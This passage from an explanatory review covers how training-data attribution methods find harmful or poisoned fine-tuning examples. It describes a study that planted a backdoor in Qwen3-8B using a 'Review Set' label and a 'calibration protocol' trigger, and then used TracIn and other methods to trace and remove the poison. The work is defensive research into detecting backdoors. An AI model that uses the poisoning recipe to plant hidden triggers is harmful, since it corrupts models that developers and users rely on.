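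They then added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals to toxic requests. The scores fell to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.48. EK-FAC's score fell from 0.61 to 0.33, so correcting for curvature didn't prevent the confusion. These look-alikes resemble CATT's distractors but are more realistic, because developers often add refusals to make a model safer. Deleting them by mistake could make the model less safe.

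WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, scored 0.83 without the look-alikes and 0.82 with them. Someone who only wants to remove openly toxic text should therefore use such a classifier. Attribution is more useful when the bad examples look harmless on their own.

### Choosing which output to trace

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in the training data and later activates with a signal. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used one to show how much attribution depends on the chosen output. They argue that influence has no definite value until someone specifies the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data and how the model would be trained after that change. Two exact methods can therefore give different results if they differ in any of these specifications.

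They demonstrated this with logistic regression on FashionMNIST, where they could calculate the effects of a training step exactly. They ranked training examples by their effect on the query's loss, and then by their effect on the logit of the correct class, which is its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The two rankings put only about 70% of pairs in the same order. They can differ because an example may raise the correct class's logit and every other logit by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged.

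For the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, on 5,000 school science questions with explanations and lettered answers. In 500 poisoned examples, the prompt had the label "Review Set" and a note about a "calibration protocol", and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the same note but the label "Practice Set" and a correct answer. The model learned to give the attacker's wrong answer to 81% of new questions that had both the "Review Set" label and the note, while its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 94%.

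The table shows how well each method found the poisoned examples for each output traced. Scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, and a random ranking would score 0.105.

| Output traced | TracIn | Grad-Dot | TRAK | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the explanation | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.088 |
| Loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 0.092 | 0.089 | 0.091 |
| Answer's lead over the next choice | 0.782 | 0.180 | 0.184 | 0.207 |
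| Logit of the answer | 0.872 | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.183 |

TracIn's near-chance result with the explanation loss isn't evidence against TracIn. The poisoned examples had normal explanations and changed only the final letter, so the explanation loss didn't measure the planted behaviour. The loss on the whole response includes the letter but averages it with all the explanation's tokens, which hides the letter's contribution much as averaging hides the useful tokens in a CATT document.

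With the answer's logit, TracIn was by far the best method. Harmless examples with the same note made up only 0.1% of its top 500, compared with 21% for similarity of hidden states, which scored 0.49. TracIn's lead over Grad-Dot may come from its use of earlier checkpoints, when the model hadn't yet learned the poisoned answers and their gradients were larger. But LESS normally uses several checkpoints too and did poorly, so this may not be the whole explanation.

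Li and colleagues then removed each method's top 500 examples and retrained the model with the same seed.

| Examples removed | Share of the poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 81% |
| Grad-Dot, answer logit | 22% | 80% |
| TracIn, explanation loss | 11% | 80% |
| TracIn, whole response | 50% | 56% |
| TracIn, answer's lead | 75% | 5% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84% | 5% |
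| All poisoned examples | 100% | 5% |

This is one of the clearest successes for gradient tracing in a removal test. It also shows that the effect of removing poison isn't additive, since removing 22% of the poisoned examples changed almost nothing, while removing 75% worked as well as removing them all. A developer who tested TracIn's scores by deleting only a few of the top examples could wrongly conclude that the scores were useless. The 56% figure for the whole response averages three runs with very different results.

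The result held up well on Gemma 2 9B, where TracIn with the answer's logit scored 0.86. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored only 0.46, while hidden-state similarity scored 0.63. Llama had also learned the backdoor less well, with an attack success rate of 49%.

Tracing the logit isn't always the best choice. When the researchers attached explanations from other questions to some examples, tracing the explanation loss worked better for finding those examples than tracing outputs based on the answer. For wrong labels in CIFAR-10, replacing the loss with the logit raised TracIn's score from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered the score of influence functions from 0.54 to 0.42.

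The query also has to include both the note that triggers the backdoor and the attacker's answer. Without the note in the prompt, TracIn's score for the attacker's answer fell from 0.87 to 0.31. With the note but the correct answer as the target, the score was 0.06, which is worse than chance. TracIn can therefore help developers find the source of a backdoor once they know its trigger and the output it produces, but these results don't show that it can reveal a backdoor nobody has noticed.
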